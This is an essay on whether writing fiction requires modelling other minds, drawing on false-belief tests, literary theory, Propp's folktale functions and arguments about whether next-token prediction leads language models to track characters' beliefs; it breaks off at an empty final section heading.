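# Does writing fiction require modelling other minds, and what does AI fiction show about how language models understand intentions?

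## What it means to model a mind, and what a story asks of its writer

Stories are mostly about people who want things and act on beliefs that may be wrong. Following a story draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now write fiction that many readers enjoy, so whether a writer needs this ability, and how much of it, has become a practical question. If writing a convincing villain requires working out what the victim believes, then a program that writes convincing villains seems to have the ability too. Some people further infer that it can work out what its users want.

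Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a radio segment from 2 December, reported that authors had lost publishing deals, or had their books removed from shelves, after being accused of using AI. It also covered *Bot or not*, new research that Deena Weisberg of Villanova University co-authored. In its first study, 1,498 adults read either a human-written story or an AI-generated one. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, and they rated a story higher on both counts when they thought a person had written it. Neither rating measures whether the characters' beliefs and motives are coherent, which is the relevant question for modelling minds.

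### Theory of mind and the misplaced object

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, a creature has a theory of mind if it attributes states such as purpose, knowledge or belief to itself and to other creatures. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to make predictions. In *The lazy mindreader*, a dissertation on literature and social thinking, van Duijn (2016) prefers the word "mindreading", because attributing a belief to somebody may be nothing like holding a theory.

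Perspective-taking is the everyday use of this ability to work out how a situation looks to someone who knows or wants different things. It is best tested with a false belief, which the storyteller or tester knows to be wrong, because someone who assumes that everybody knows the facts will predict much other behaviour correctly but will fail to predict what a person with a false belief does.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the classic test on this in 1983. A boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where he will look for it when he comes back. To answer "in the cupboard", a child has to report what the boy thinks rather than where the chocolate is. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reproduces their summary of the results. None of the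 three- to four-year-olds got both of the test's stories right, against 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Bad memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the first hiding place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

The experimenters then continued the story in a way that is closer to fiction. The boy now wants either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to tell a friend the truth. Because he is wrong about where the chocolate is, he will send the friend to the cupboard and the rival to the drawer, where it actually is. Children who had predicted his search correctly also got this right 85% of the time, and the same reasoning would let them follow a fair amount of stage comedy.

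Passing the test takes more than theory of mind. As Bloom and German (2000) point out, the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, see that the absent one could not have watched the move, and remember both locations. A child who fails may have had trouble with any of these. A pass can also mislead once the test is famous, because anyone who has seen the story often enough can answer by rote. This is a serious worry for language models.

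### The steward's letter

Suppose a steward runs a country estate for an owner who lives abroad. He has stolen from it for years, and anyone who added up the columns in the estate's ledger would see this. The owner never does, but he would notice if the ledger disappeared, so the steward cannot burn it. Then the owner's niece and heir moves in and says she will start going through the office papers on Monday. She does not know that they include a ledger. The steward forges a letter from her uncle saying that he has changed his will and wants her gone by the weekend. She believes it and leaves.

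| Step | The steward | The niece | The uncle |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves in | Knows of the thefts and that the ledger shows them; wants nobody to read it | Believes that she is the heir and that the steward is honest; does not know that the ledger exists | Wants her to inherit; believes that the steward is honest |
| She announces her plan for Monday | Believes that she will find the ledger and expose him; wants her gone first | Wants to learn how the estate runs | Believes that she is settling in |
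| He forges the letter | Knows that the uncle still wants her to inherit; wants her to believe the opposite | As before | As before; does not know that the letter exists |
| She reads it | Believes that the letter has convinced her | Believes, falsely, that her uncle has disinherited her; wants to leave | As before |
| She leaves | Believes that he is safe | Still believes the letter; still does not know of the ledger | Believes, falsely, that she is in the house |

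The niece's departure is the only dignified thing to do according to her column of the table, even though the facts, which never change, make it absurd for her to walk away from her own property. The writer has to base her actions on her column. The letter is harder to write because the steward has to take other people's perspectives too. He must sound like the uncle, mention only what the uncle could know, and give a reason the niece will believe. If the letter complains about the gate she damaged on Tuesday, she may well wonder how her uncle heard about it from abroad.

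Now suppose that the niece, stepping into her carriage, says she pities whoever has to make sense of that ledger. The remark is natural for a departing heir, but it breaks the plot because she does not know the ledger exists. If she has read it after all, she knows the steward is a thief and has every reason to stay and distrust a letter that suits him so well. The steward should also turn pale at the remark. If he only bows and shuts the carriage door, he no longer seems to have a motive for the forgery.

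The same line could also be the best one in the story. Perhaps she read the ledger on her first night, has seen through the letter, and is leaving to fetch her uncle. The line is a clue if the rest of the story bears out the knowledge it implies and a blunder if not, so readers can't judge it on its own.

### Counting the levels

A nested mental state is a mental state about another mental state. The steward *wants* the niece to *believe* that her uncle no longer *wants* her to inherit, which has three levels, one for each italicized verb. In the version where she has read the ledger and hides that she has, there are four levels, because she *wants* the steward to *believe* that she *believes* that her uncle no longer *wants* her to inherit.

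Researchers count levels differently. Some include the observer, so that "the reader knows" in "the reader knows that the steward wants ..." adds a level, while others leave the observer out. The same human limit can therefore appear as "fifth order" in one experiment and "fourth order" in another. It is simplest to count only the characters and add one for the reader where a source does so.

van Duijn, in a chapter written with two colleagues, Sluiter and Verhagen, applies the count to Shakespeare's *Othello*, with the audience as the first level. Iago wants revenge because the general, Othello, has promoted Cassio over his head, and he sets out to persuade Othello that his bride Desdemona is unfaithful with Cassio. That much takes four levels. By the end of the second act it takes six: the audience believe that Iago intends Cassio to believe that Desdemona intends Othello to believe that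 Cassio did not intend to disturb the peace. Written out like this it is close to unreadable, and yet audiences have followed the play for centuries.

That chapter's explanation is that nobody following the play has to read such a sentence, because no sentence in *Othello* expresses more than three mental states at once. A ten-million-word corpus of spoken Dutch, including a million words of fiction read aloud, also contains no sentence with four nested clauses of thinking or saying, and fewer than five with three. Narrative instead conveys who thinks what by introducing the characters one by one, shifting the viewpoint among them, dividing the scheme into episodes and repeating what matters. The chapter also casts doubt on the experiments behind the supposed limit, in which people heard short stories and then answered increasingly complex questions. They may have understood the situation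 but been confused by the grammar of the questions.

This is a reason to be wary of treating a high count as a measure of mental effort. A writer can build the steward's scheme scene by scene, perhaps without ever holding the whole chain in mind, but must keep track of who has seen the ledger.

### Three claims that people run together

The reasoning that leads from good AI fiction to a grasp of real people's wishes has three parts:

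1. Good fiction requires modelling minds.
2. Language models that write good fiction therefore model minds.
3. Models that do so understand what real people intend.

Even if every human author must model other minds to write fiction, this would tell us little about language models if they can produce the same text by other means, having absorbed far more writing than any person. A model's fiction is also evidence that it understands minds only if the story handles its characters' minds well. Lovely sentences about the estate in autumn don't show that the model understands the niece's false belief. Readers also readily attribute minds to things that have none. van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, recalls a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of geometrical shapes. One viewer described lovers and a villain, a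 large triangle who "spies the young love". A reader's feeling that the steward has a mind is likewise partly the reader's own work.

The claim about real people is a further step, and I think it is the one that slips by most easily.

Novelists decide what their characters want, so what they write about those wants can be inconsistent with the rest of the book but can hardly be mistaken. Someone reading a real person's message has to infer what that person wants, often from a few hurried words, and can be wrong even when the guess is fluent.

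"Requires" needs pinning down too, since people who call theory of mind a prerequisite for fiction may mean any of several things. Taken strictly, they mean that it is logically necessary: a good story without it is impossible. One counterexample sinks that, and cheap ones exist. Someone who copies out *Othello* in a language they cannot read has produced a good play without a thought for Iago. (A defender can answer that the modelling did take place, in Shakespeare. The answer has some force, and it matters for programs that learn from other people's books.)

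A more interesting reading is that, in practice, writers with ordinary limits of time, memory and reading cannot reliably produce good fiction without modelling other minds. Evidence for this would be that their plots stop making sense when they lose that ability. Or "require" may be too strong, and modelling may only help, so that writers who do it well tend to write better but others manage without it. A correlation between skill at reading minds and skill at fiction would support only this weaker claim. The answer may also vary with the story, since a mood piece about a storm needs less modelling than a plot about a forged letter.

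"Modelling" also has two meanings. It can mean performance, the ability to keep track of beliefs and motives and work out what follows from them. If the niece instead finds the ledger on her first night, a system that models her in this sense will change how she takes the letter and what the steward ought to notice. Modelling can also mean felt experience, as when a novelist says that she felt the niece's humiliation as she wrote. In people the two often occur together, and "she understands her characters" covers both. Tests of what a model writes provide evidence about performance, as do studies of its internal representations, the patterns in its activity that carry information about something such as a character's belief. Neither settles whether a model feels anything, and the three claims don't depend on the answer.

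### How language models learn to write

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ₜ₋₁) over the text, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not explicitly involve minds, but after "The niece put down the letter and", a model that has registered what she now believes will assign a higher probability to "rang for her trunk" than to "went to inspect her property". Much of the dispute is about whether models register such beliefs or predict correctly from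 surface resemblance to similar scenes.

The training text includes many stories. Van Dijk notes that GPT-3, a 2020 model, learned in part from almost a billion tokens of self-published books. He also reports that Sap and colleagues (2022) suggest books and newspapers may leave too much about mental states implicit for a model to learn about them. The Dutch corpus gives this some support, at least for deeply nested mental states, which writers almost never spell out in a sentence.

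Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Typically, developers train the model on examples of good replies, then have it produce its own, which people, other models or automatic checks score. Further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Much of the model's fluency is there before this stage, but post-training adds a tendency to answer requests, keep to a house style and avoid writing certain things. These tendencies make a model's fiction harder to judge. If its steward turns out to be a mild man who confesses on the last page, the model may be unable to represent how a thief thinks, or it may have learned to write gentle endings because they score well. A reader cannot tell which from that story alone.

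## The view that fiction cannot be written without modelling minds

In *The Secret Life of Literature*, the literary scholar Lisa Zunshine (2022) argues that almost all fiction depends on who believes what, not only plots about things like forged letters. In her account, readers of novels, plays and narrative poems must constantly nest mental states at least three deep to make sense of what they read. Everyday life seldom requires this. When a neighbour walks towards his car, it is usually enough to assume that he wants to go somewhere. Newspaper articles and textbooks can also work with only one or two levels, but literature "as we know it today" cannot. She also counts the mental states of narrators, authors and readers, but only where they add something to the passage.

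Her first example is the fence in *Tom Sawyer*. Tom has to whitewash it, pretends to be absorbed in the work, and soon has other boys paying him for a turn with the brush. To explain why the boys do his chore, one has to say not only that Tom wants them to do it, but also that he *wants* them to *think* that he *enjoys* whitewashing. The explanation needs all three verbs, because Tom's performance has no purpose without "wants", and the boys have no reason to pay if either "think" or "enjoys" is missing.

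Authors leave most of this nesting unstated, and the version they do state may not be the one that matters. E. M. Forster's *Howards End* contains the sentence "Ought Margaret to know what Helen knew the Basts to know?" Margaret is engaged to Henry Wilcox. Her sister Helen has discovered that Henry once had an affair with the woman who is now Leonard Bast's partner, and she takes the problem to their brother Tibby. Zunshine points out that the sentence comes in a paragraph about how much such problems bore Tibby, so it reads as a parody of them. She then follows the secret through the neighbouring chapters, where each sister is trying to protect the other from something they both know. Margaret already knows about the affair and has forgiven Henry. She has written Helen a note in the hope of keeping it from her, but she had a headache and worded it badly, and Helen concludes that Henry made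 her write it.

With Douglas Whalen, Michael Holquist and others, Zunshine tested whether readers agree on such counts. The team wrote 84 short vignettes with between zero and five levels, keeping the style drab because metaphors and allusions add mental states of their own. Participants' counts matched the team's about three-quarters of the time and came within one level in 94% of cases. The counts matched only about half the time on twelve sentences from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. This disagreement fits the view Zunshine had already set out in *The Secret Life of Fiction* (2015), that nesting is in the experience of reading and not in the text itself, so two people can nest the same passage differently.

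This makes it harder to draw a claim about writers from her account. If readers build the levels, they may also build them for a text whose producer had none in mind, much as one viewer saw a villain in a moving triangle. One of her examples is a complete story by Joy Williams: "We were not interested the way we thought we would be interested." Someone could come up with that sentence while thinking only about their own mind. Forster's crossed purposes are better evidence, because they run over several chapters and one careless line in which Margaret is surprised by the news would have spoiled them.

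Zunshine also thinks that breaking the pattern would be hard but not impossible, and she ends her book by imagining a novelist who sets out to do it. Her account therefore supports the practical reading of "requires" but not the strict logical one. She took a graduate seminar in creative writing to find out whether writers know they are following the pattern, and found that they mostly don't. This doesn't undermine her account, since people work out each other's motives all day without noticing.

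### What the reader has to believe

The table of the steward's scheme had a column for each of the three characters. A writer needs a fourth column for the reader. If the first chapter shows the steward practising the uncle's signature, the reader knows something the niece doesn't when she opens the letter, which is dramatic irony. If the writer holds the forgery back, the reader is fooled along with her and surprised later. The events on the estate and the characters' three columns are the same in both versions.

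Irony of this kind is about as old as literature. In *The Epic of Gilgamesh*, from around 2100 BC, a god warns a man of a coming flood and tells him to explain his boat to the neighbours by saying that the heavens will soon rain abundance on them. The joke is cruel, and it works only on an audience that knows about the flood and knows that the neighbours don't. Zunshine finds a gentler case in *Rosie's Walk*, a picture book in which a hen goes for a walk without noticing that a fox is after her. Preschoolers enjoy knowing about the fox when the hen doesn't.

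Suspense takes finer control, because the reader must know enough to fear for the niece but not enough to be sure how things will end. If the reader learns that the uncle is already on the boat home with a copy of his real will, the letter loses most of its menace, although the niece is as miserable as before. A writer who tracked only the characters would not notice the change.

A fair mystery may be the hardest of all to write, because readers should fail to guess the answer and yet agree afterwards that they had everything they needed. Suppose the forged letter does complain about the damaged gate. On a first reading, the complaint should pass for an uncle's bad temper, but on a second it should prove that whoever wrote the letter was on the estate that week. The writer, who knows about the forgery, has to judge how the complaint looks to a reader who doesn't, much as someone taking the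 misplaced-chocolate test has to judge what the boy who left the room believes.

A novelist cannot be mistaken about what a character wants, but can badly misjudge whether readers have guessed it, and finds out when the reviews arrive. A writer who keeps judging this correctly must have some reliable way of anticipating readers, though it need not involve thinking about them each time. Writers can ask friends who read a draft when they guessed, or follow a rule of the trade, such as hiding the important object in the middle of a list. Whoever devised that rule presumably had a reader's attention in mind, but someone who applies it need not, and a writer who recombines the patterns of other stories picks up many such rules at once.

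### Predicting the text means predicting its author

The remaining argument applies directly to language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Somebody can produce a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, just by multiplying primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Somebody can make up the nonsense word "mongo" without a thought, while a predictor has to give that word a reasonable probability before it appears. People also make mistakes without trying to, and a predictor has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4, then the newest model, "is being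 asked to model what you were thinking".

If Yudkowsky is right, predicting a story well may take more modelling of minds than writing one does. The author of the steward's story can decide that the niece leaves, but a predictor has to work out from the page that the letter has convinced her and that the author is the sort who will let the steward get away with it for now.

The day after GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, illustrated the idea with a detective novel. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) introduces and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes. Sutskever described a novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective gathers everybody together on the last page and is about to name the culprit. The better a model gets at predicting the next word,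 he argued, the more it understands the book. Huang added that it would have to weigh up the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions. Speaking to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued more generally that people behave as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction."

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still argue along these lines in *The Persona Selection Model*. They give a passage that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before any post-training, in which Linda asks an old colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The researchers argue that generating this requires modelling what Linda and David believe, intend and want, and they compare the model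 to an author who has to do the same. The example doesn't fully support their claim, because a friend who turns out to be a rival is a stock situation and the passage states outright what Linda doesn't know. A model that had learned only how such stories usually go might have written it too.

### What a belief is worth in bits

We can use the training task to quantify the pressure that Yudkowsky and Sutskever describe. Suppose that after the niece reads the letter, she either packs or stays. She packs with probability 0.9 if she believes the letter and 0.1 if she doesn't. In the training text, half of all such nieces believe it.

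Training charges a predictor −log *p* for giving probability *p* to what actually came next, and with logarithms to base 2 the charge comes out in bits. A predictor that ignores the niece's belief sees her pack half the time. It can do no better than give each continuation 0.5, which costs −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A predictor that tracks her belief gives 0.9 to the likelier continuation and is right nine times in ten, so its average cost is

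−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

Tracking the belief therefore lowers the loss by about 0.53 bits, and training will push the model towards anything that achieves this reduction. The uncle has not disinherited anybody, so a predictor that used only the facts would give a probability of 0.9 to her staying. Whenever she believed the letter, the predictor's loss would average about 3 bits. This is the same mistake made by the child who expects the boy to look for his chocolate in the drawer.

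A predictor can make this saving only if it can infer her belief from the text so far. If the text gives no clue to her belief, no predictor can average a loss below 1 bit. If the text contains a hint that points to the right belief four times in five, the best available prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the saving drops to 0.17 bits. The saving also drops when one of the beliefs is rare. If only one niece in twenty sees through the letter, a predictor that ignores belief can assign packing a probability of 0.86 and lose 0.58 bits on average, so tracking belief saves only 0.12. The pressure to notice an unusual belief can therefore be slight, even in stories whose plots depend on one.

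The same arithmetic somewhat weakens Sutskever's example of the detective novel. With eight equally likely suspects, a predictor that has solved the case saves 3 bits on the culprit's name, once, in a book of perhaps a hundred thousand words. It could save part of that without solving anything, by betting on the least suspicious guest or by having seen a review that gave away the ending. The example still holds up because the murderer's secret affects how he answers questions throughout the book and which ones he avoids, so a predictor that suspects him early will save a little on many sentences.

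### The encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network responds to this pressure, using an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

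The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned to write articles that resembled the work of individual authors. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state partway through an article identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The network learned to recognise and impersonate authors without being trained specifically to do so, because identifying the author helps to predict what comes next.

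Andreas uses this and studies of larger models to argue that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people in it, and that these representations then influence what the models write. His best example outside the toy world comes from product reviews. In 2017 Sutskever and two colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and 92% of the time it agreed with star ratings that the network had never seen. Raising or lowering that unit's value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Sutskever told Huang that this result strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking before the first GPT.

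In both experiments, prediction alone produces something that carries information about an author's state and affects the output. But the states are simple. Liking a pair of trousers is much simpler than wanting a niece to believe that her uncle has changed his mind, and the encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no desires. Neither experiment involves anyone thinking about what someone else thinks. Andreas himself calls such findings narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

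### Why the pressure settles less than it seems to

A half-bit saving rewards a model for carrying the relevant information in any form. If two versions of the niece's story make different next words likely, a model that reduces both to the same internal summary has to make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong about at least one. Its summary must keep the distinctions that affect the next word, according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), but need not keep every fact in the text. The form of the summary can also vary, because any reversible linear transformation of an adequate summary is adequate too (*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026). *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) likewise allows for several summaries that serve the same prediction.

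A model might therefore represent the belief as the niece's own, with consequences for whatever she does next. Or it might use a cruder marker, roughly "the letter was followed by tears", which also makes packing likelier. If nieces who believe the letter nearly always weep and those who see through it hardly ever do, either representation provides nearly all of the 0.53 bits. Their predictions differ when the niece sees through the letter but weeps because a man she trusted has tried to cheat her. The crude marker still predicts that she will pack, while a model that tracks her belief predicts that she will stay. Such scenes are presumably rare in the training text, so learning to predict ordinary text does little to favour tracking her belief over using the marker. Finding out which one a model has learned requires changing the story in unusual ways or examining the model's internal representations.

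Training may also fail to reach either. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its title describes the models while its argument describes only their training task. The same reviewer noted that developers now use much besides the prediction of human text, so the argument covers only part of a current model's training. Yudkowsky described a narrower aim in the discussion, which was to rebut the idea that the task stops rewarding improvement at human level. A commenter in the thread also observed that what a training objective would reward tells us very little about what a system will learn to do, since people would profit from predicting lottery numbers but don't learn to.

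Andreas gives more specific reasons why language models can fail to model people. Models that learn about hidden causes from text alone often learn the wrong ones, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per word may be unable to plan as far ahead as the people it is modelling. One model he tested continued a memoir by saying that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then had her recall that her mother always made it for her as a child. That model dates from 2022, so its mistake is poor evidence about current models. The obstacles he lists apply more widely, although models that write out their reasoning before answering can partly overcome the limit on computation.

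Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepts that GPTs are predictors, but says the training task does not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. The commenter suggests asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person reasoning about the story step by step would write. If the second request gets better answers, some of the model's ability comes from having copied useful steps of human thought. The commenter thinks that a predictor close to the ideal would have almost no use for such copying, but expects AI to transform the world well before any model gets that close, so the question has to be answered with evidence.

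In fiction, a model taking the first route would work out that the niece believes the letter and predict from this what the author will write. On the second route, the model would reproduce the kind of sentence authors write, such as "The hand was her uncle's; there could be no mistake". The story would then stay coherent because each sentence constrains the next, and some of the modelling would take place in the text, a line at a time.

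People who think good fiction requires modelling minds can answer that the second route is modelling too, at least in the sense of performance. If a model copies the steps by which people work out what someone believes, and gets the right belief in new cases because the steps are sound, little seems to be missing. Another answer, which draws on Zunshine, is that if authors leave most motives unstated, a model can't copy them and has to supply them itself. But motives that authors leave out are also harder to learn.

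One of Yudkowsky's critics in the thread offers a further answer, perhaps unintentionally. The critic argues that a predictor with limited resources won't try to foresee "mongo", because random choices take too many resources to predict. Systematic errors are easier to predict, and the simplest way is often to run the process that produces them. The niece's error is systematic. She trusts the steward, doesn't know about the ledger and recognises her uncle's handwriting. Anyone who reasons from those premises will start packing, so a compact way to predict her is to reason as she does.

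Defenders can also question the assumption that prediction is a poor route to understanding. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, appeals to predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. If that theory is right, human understanding of other people also grew out of prediction, so the fact that a model only predicts the next word does not show that it lacks understanding. But two systems can learn from similar tasks and end up with different solutions. Yudkowsky himself wrote that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do, since predicting text is a different and harder job than being a person.

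## The view that stories can be written from the patterns of other stories

On the opposing view, a new story can come from rearranging the parts of old ones, without anybody working out afresh what the characters believe. Anyone who has read enough stories about forged letters knows that the villain wants somebody out of the way, the letter arrives, the victim believes it and leaves, and the truth comes out near the end. People who hold this view think such knowledge is enough to write with. They can still accept that readers think about characters' minds, and that Forster did.

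### Thirty-one steps to a wedding

The folklorist Vladimir Propp (1968), in *Morphology of the Folktale*, first published in Russian in 1928, analysed a hundred fairy tales and found the same structure in all of them. He divided it into 31 "functions", which are characters' actions defined by what they contribute to the plot, regardless of whether a dragon, a witch or a stepmother performs them. Tales leave out many of the functions, but the ones they include nearly always come in the same order.

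The early functions run roughly as follows. Somebody leaves home, and the hero breaks a prohibition. The villain seeks information, gets it, and tries to deceive the victim, who falls for it. The villain then does some harm, which Propp called villainy. He listed 19 forms, from eating a haystack to declaring war. Every tale needs either a villainy or a lack, such as a missing bride, to set the hero moving.

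The steward's plot fits this list quite well. The uncle has gone abroad, the steward learns of the niece's plans for Monday, he deceives her, she falls for it, and the harm is expulsion, ninth on Propp's list of villainies. A writer using the list would not need the table of who believes what. Propp observed that victims in these tales *always* accept deceitful proposals, so the writer can move from the forged letter to the niece's departure without asking why she would believe it.

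Propp also concluded that characters' feelings and intentions never affect the course of the action. In his tales, a hero may set off after some marvel because his father is ill, because his father has dreamed of it, or because a wicked tsar wants to get rid of him, and the search then proceeds in the same way. The dragons mostly have no stated motive.

He also described how to make new tales. A storyteller starts with any villainy, adds one of the ways in which the hero can hear of it, and continues down the list, dropping or repeating functions at will, then assigns the functions to characters. Choosing which of the other 30 functions to include gives at most 2³⁰ outlines, or about a billion, though the true number is smaller because some functions come only in pairs. Alan Dundes, who introduced the 1968 edition, noted that the scheme already existed as a computer program.

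Propp's list is weakest in accounting for what characters know, a problem he partly noticed. A character has to know what another has done before responding to it, and the tales have devices for this. A horse tells its master that Prince Ivan has carried off the princess, and a thief climbing a wall brushes against strings that raise the alarm. In other tales, the characters simply know without being told. Listeners to a fairy tale accept this, but readers of the steward's story would not, and nothing in the list prevents the niece from mentioning the ledger as she leaves.

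Propp's list of functions contains her false belief indirectly, as a pair of events in which someone plays a trick and the victim falls for it. This is enough as long as everything that follows from the belief is stored too. But if a genuine letter from the uncle arrives the next morning, somebody has to work out what she makes of it, and Propp's functions don't help with that.

### Borrowed minds

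The pattern view is much stronger when the patterns come from novels, because human authors have already worked out what people in all sorts of situations would believe and want. A language model trained on their books can reuse the results without repeating the work, much as someone can copy out *Othello* without doing the thinking Shakespeare did. This borrowed-minds argument accepts that good fiction requires somebody to model minds, but denies that the language model has to do it.

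Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested what novels add to a model's training. They trained one version of BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, on two billion words of Wikipedia, and another on the same amount of text with a quarter of it from novels. On Wikipedia articles that neither version had seen, the one trained partly on novels did slightly worse overall, getting 63% of the missing words right against 65%. But it did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "know" and "want". On unseen novels it got 66% right against 54%, a gain of about one bit per word.

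The researchers then picked out the passages where training on novels had helped most, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character. In one, from a romance, a man clenches his jaw and the narrator explains that this means he wants to argue. Because the novelist has inferred the wish from the expression and written down both, a model can learn to pair them without making the inference. Roland and So doubt that BERT has intentions of its own, and describe what such a model writes as a "more-or-less successful synthesis of human intentions".

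This is good evidence that novels teach a model things about people that an encyclopedia doesn't, but weaker evidence about how the model uses what it learns. Guessing the word "know" is much less demanding than keeping track of who knows what, and BERT is much smaller than current models. The only comparison was with Wikipedia, so transcripts of ordinary conversation might have helped as much as fiction did.

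Borrowing patterns from other stories also has a built-in limit. If the man with the clenched jaw has just heard that his brother is dead, he probably doesn't want to argue, so a model needs either a different pattern or some grasp of what he has heard.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Roland and So use the literary scholar James Phelan's distinction between two levels of intention in fiction. Readers follow characters who pursue their own ends, while remaining aware that an author invented those characters for a purpose. Two of the best-known arguments against language models as writers are about the author's intentions, not the characters'.

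Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*, but on their account text contains no intents, however much of it a system is trained on.

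Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands and joined by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything above the water, but it becomes good at predicting how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only return the sort of praise that followed similar messages. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller argue that if its earlier replies seemed meaningful, it was because she supplied the meaning herself.

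Bender and Koller accept that the octopus in their thought experiment could manage small talk, because such messages only have to be coherent. A plot also has to be coherent, and readers don't need to build anything by following it. So a system could perhaps write coherent stories without meaning anything by them.

Several replies dispute the definition of meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if meaning is defined this way, systems that handle only form fail by definition. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the answer depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing, and a model might capture sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more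 empirical reply. Researchers can map the word representations of text-trained models onto those of vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the word alone, so text must preserve much of the world's structure. Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus, which has only text, has no access to the visual representations this mapping requires.

Researchers have also applied the argument beyond its scope. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes them for citing it as a finding about how badly particular models perform, when it is a claim of principle about training on form alone. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the octopus to stand for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. But those models were trained partly on people's ratings of answers, and Bender and Koller explicitly allow for learning from signals beyond form.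 They did give the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", a line from a thriller. Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the expectation that the octopus would be found out, but not against the definition.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give a mathematical version that needs no octopus. Let *M* be what a speaker means, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The uncertainty about *M* that remains once the listener has the utterance splits in two:

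H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for somebody who knows the context, and the second is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. A system that is given only the utterance can remove neither, however much text it has trained on. Suppose the uncle writes "Do as you please with the office", and that out of context this is as likely to be angry as kind. Any reader who has only that sentence is left with one bit of uncertainty and will be right half the time.

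Cheng and Cotterell applied the theory to a real case, about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, and did so in a fifth of these lines. Under the theory, the highest possible accuracy in identifying the pronoun from the words alone is about 93%. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters all scored below that, and did little better than the 85% achieved by guessing "I" whenever the pronoun is missing. Larger models might get closer to the limit.

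Most of the context needed to continue a novel is on its earlier pages. A fictional uncle has a temper only so far as the text establishes it, so a model that has read the first chapter is missing very little. Missing context is a much bigger problem with messages from real people, who may never have typed the fact that settles the meaning. Still, the wording often shows what somebody wants. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), every message ended with the sender presenting an object that now worked, and only the opening showed whether the sender wanted criticism or was just sharing the news. Models represented this difference internally more reliably than they acted on it.

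### Ten thousand choices

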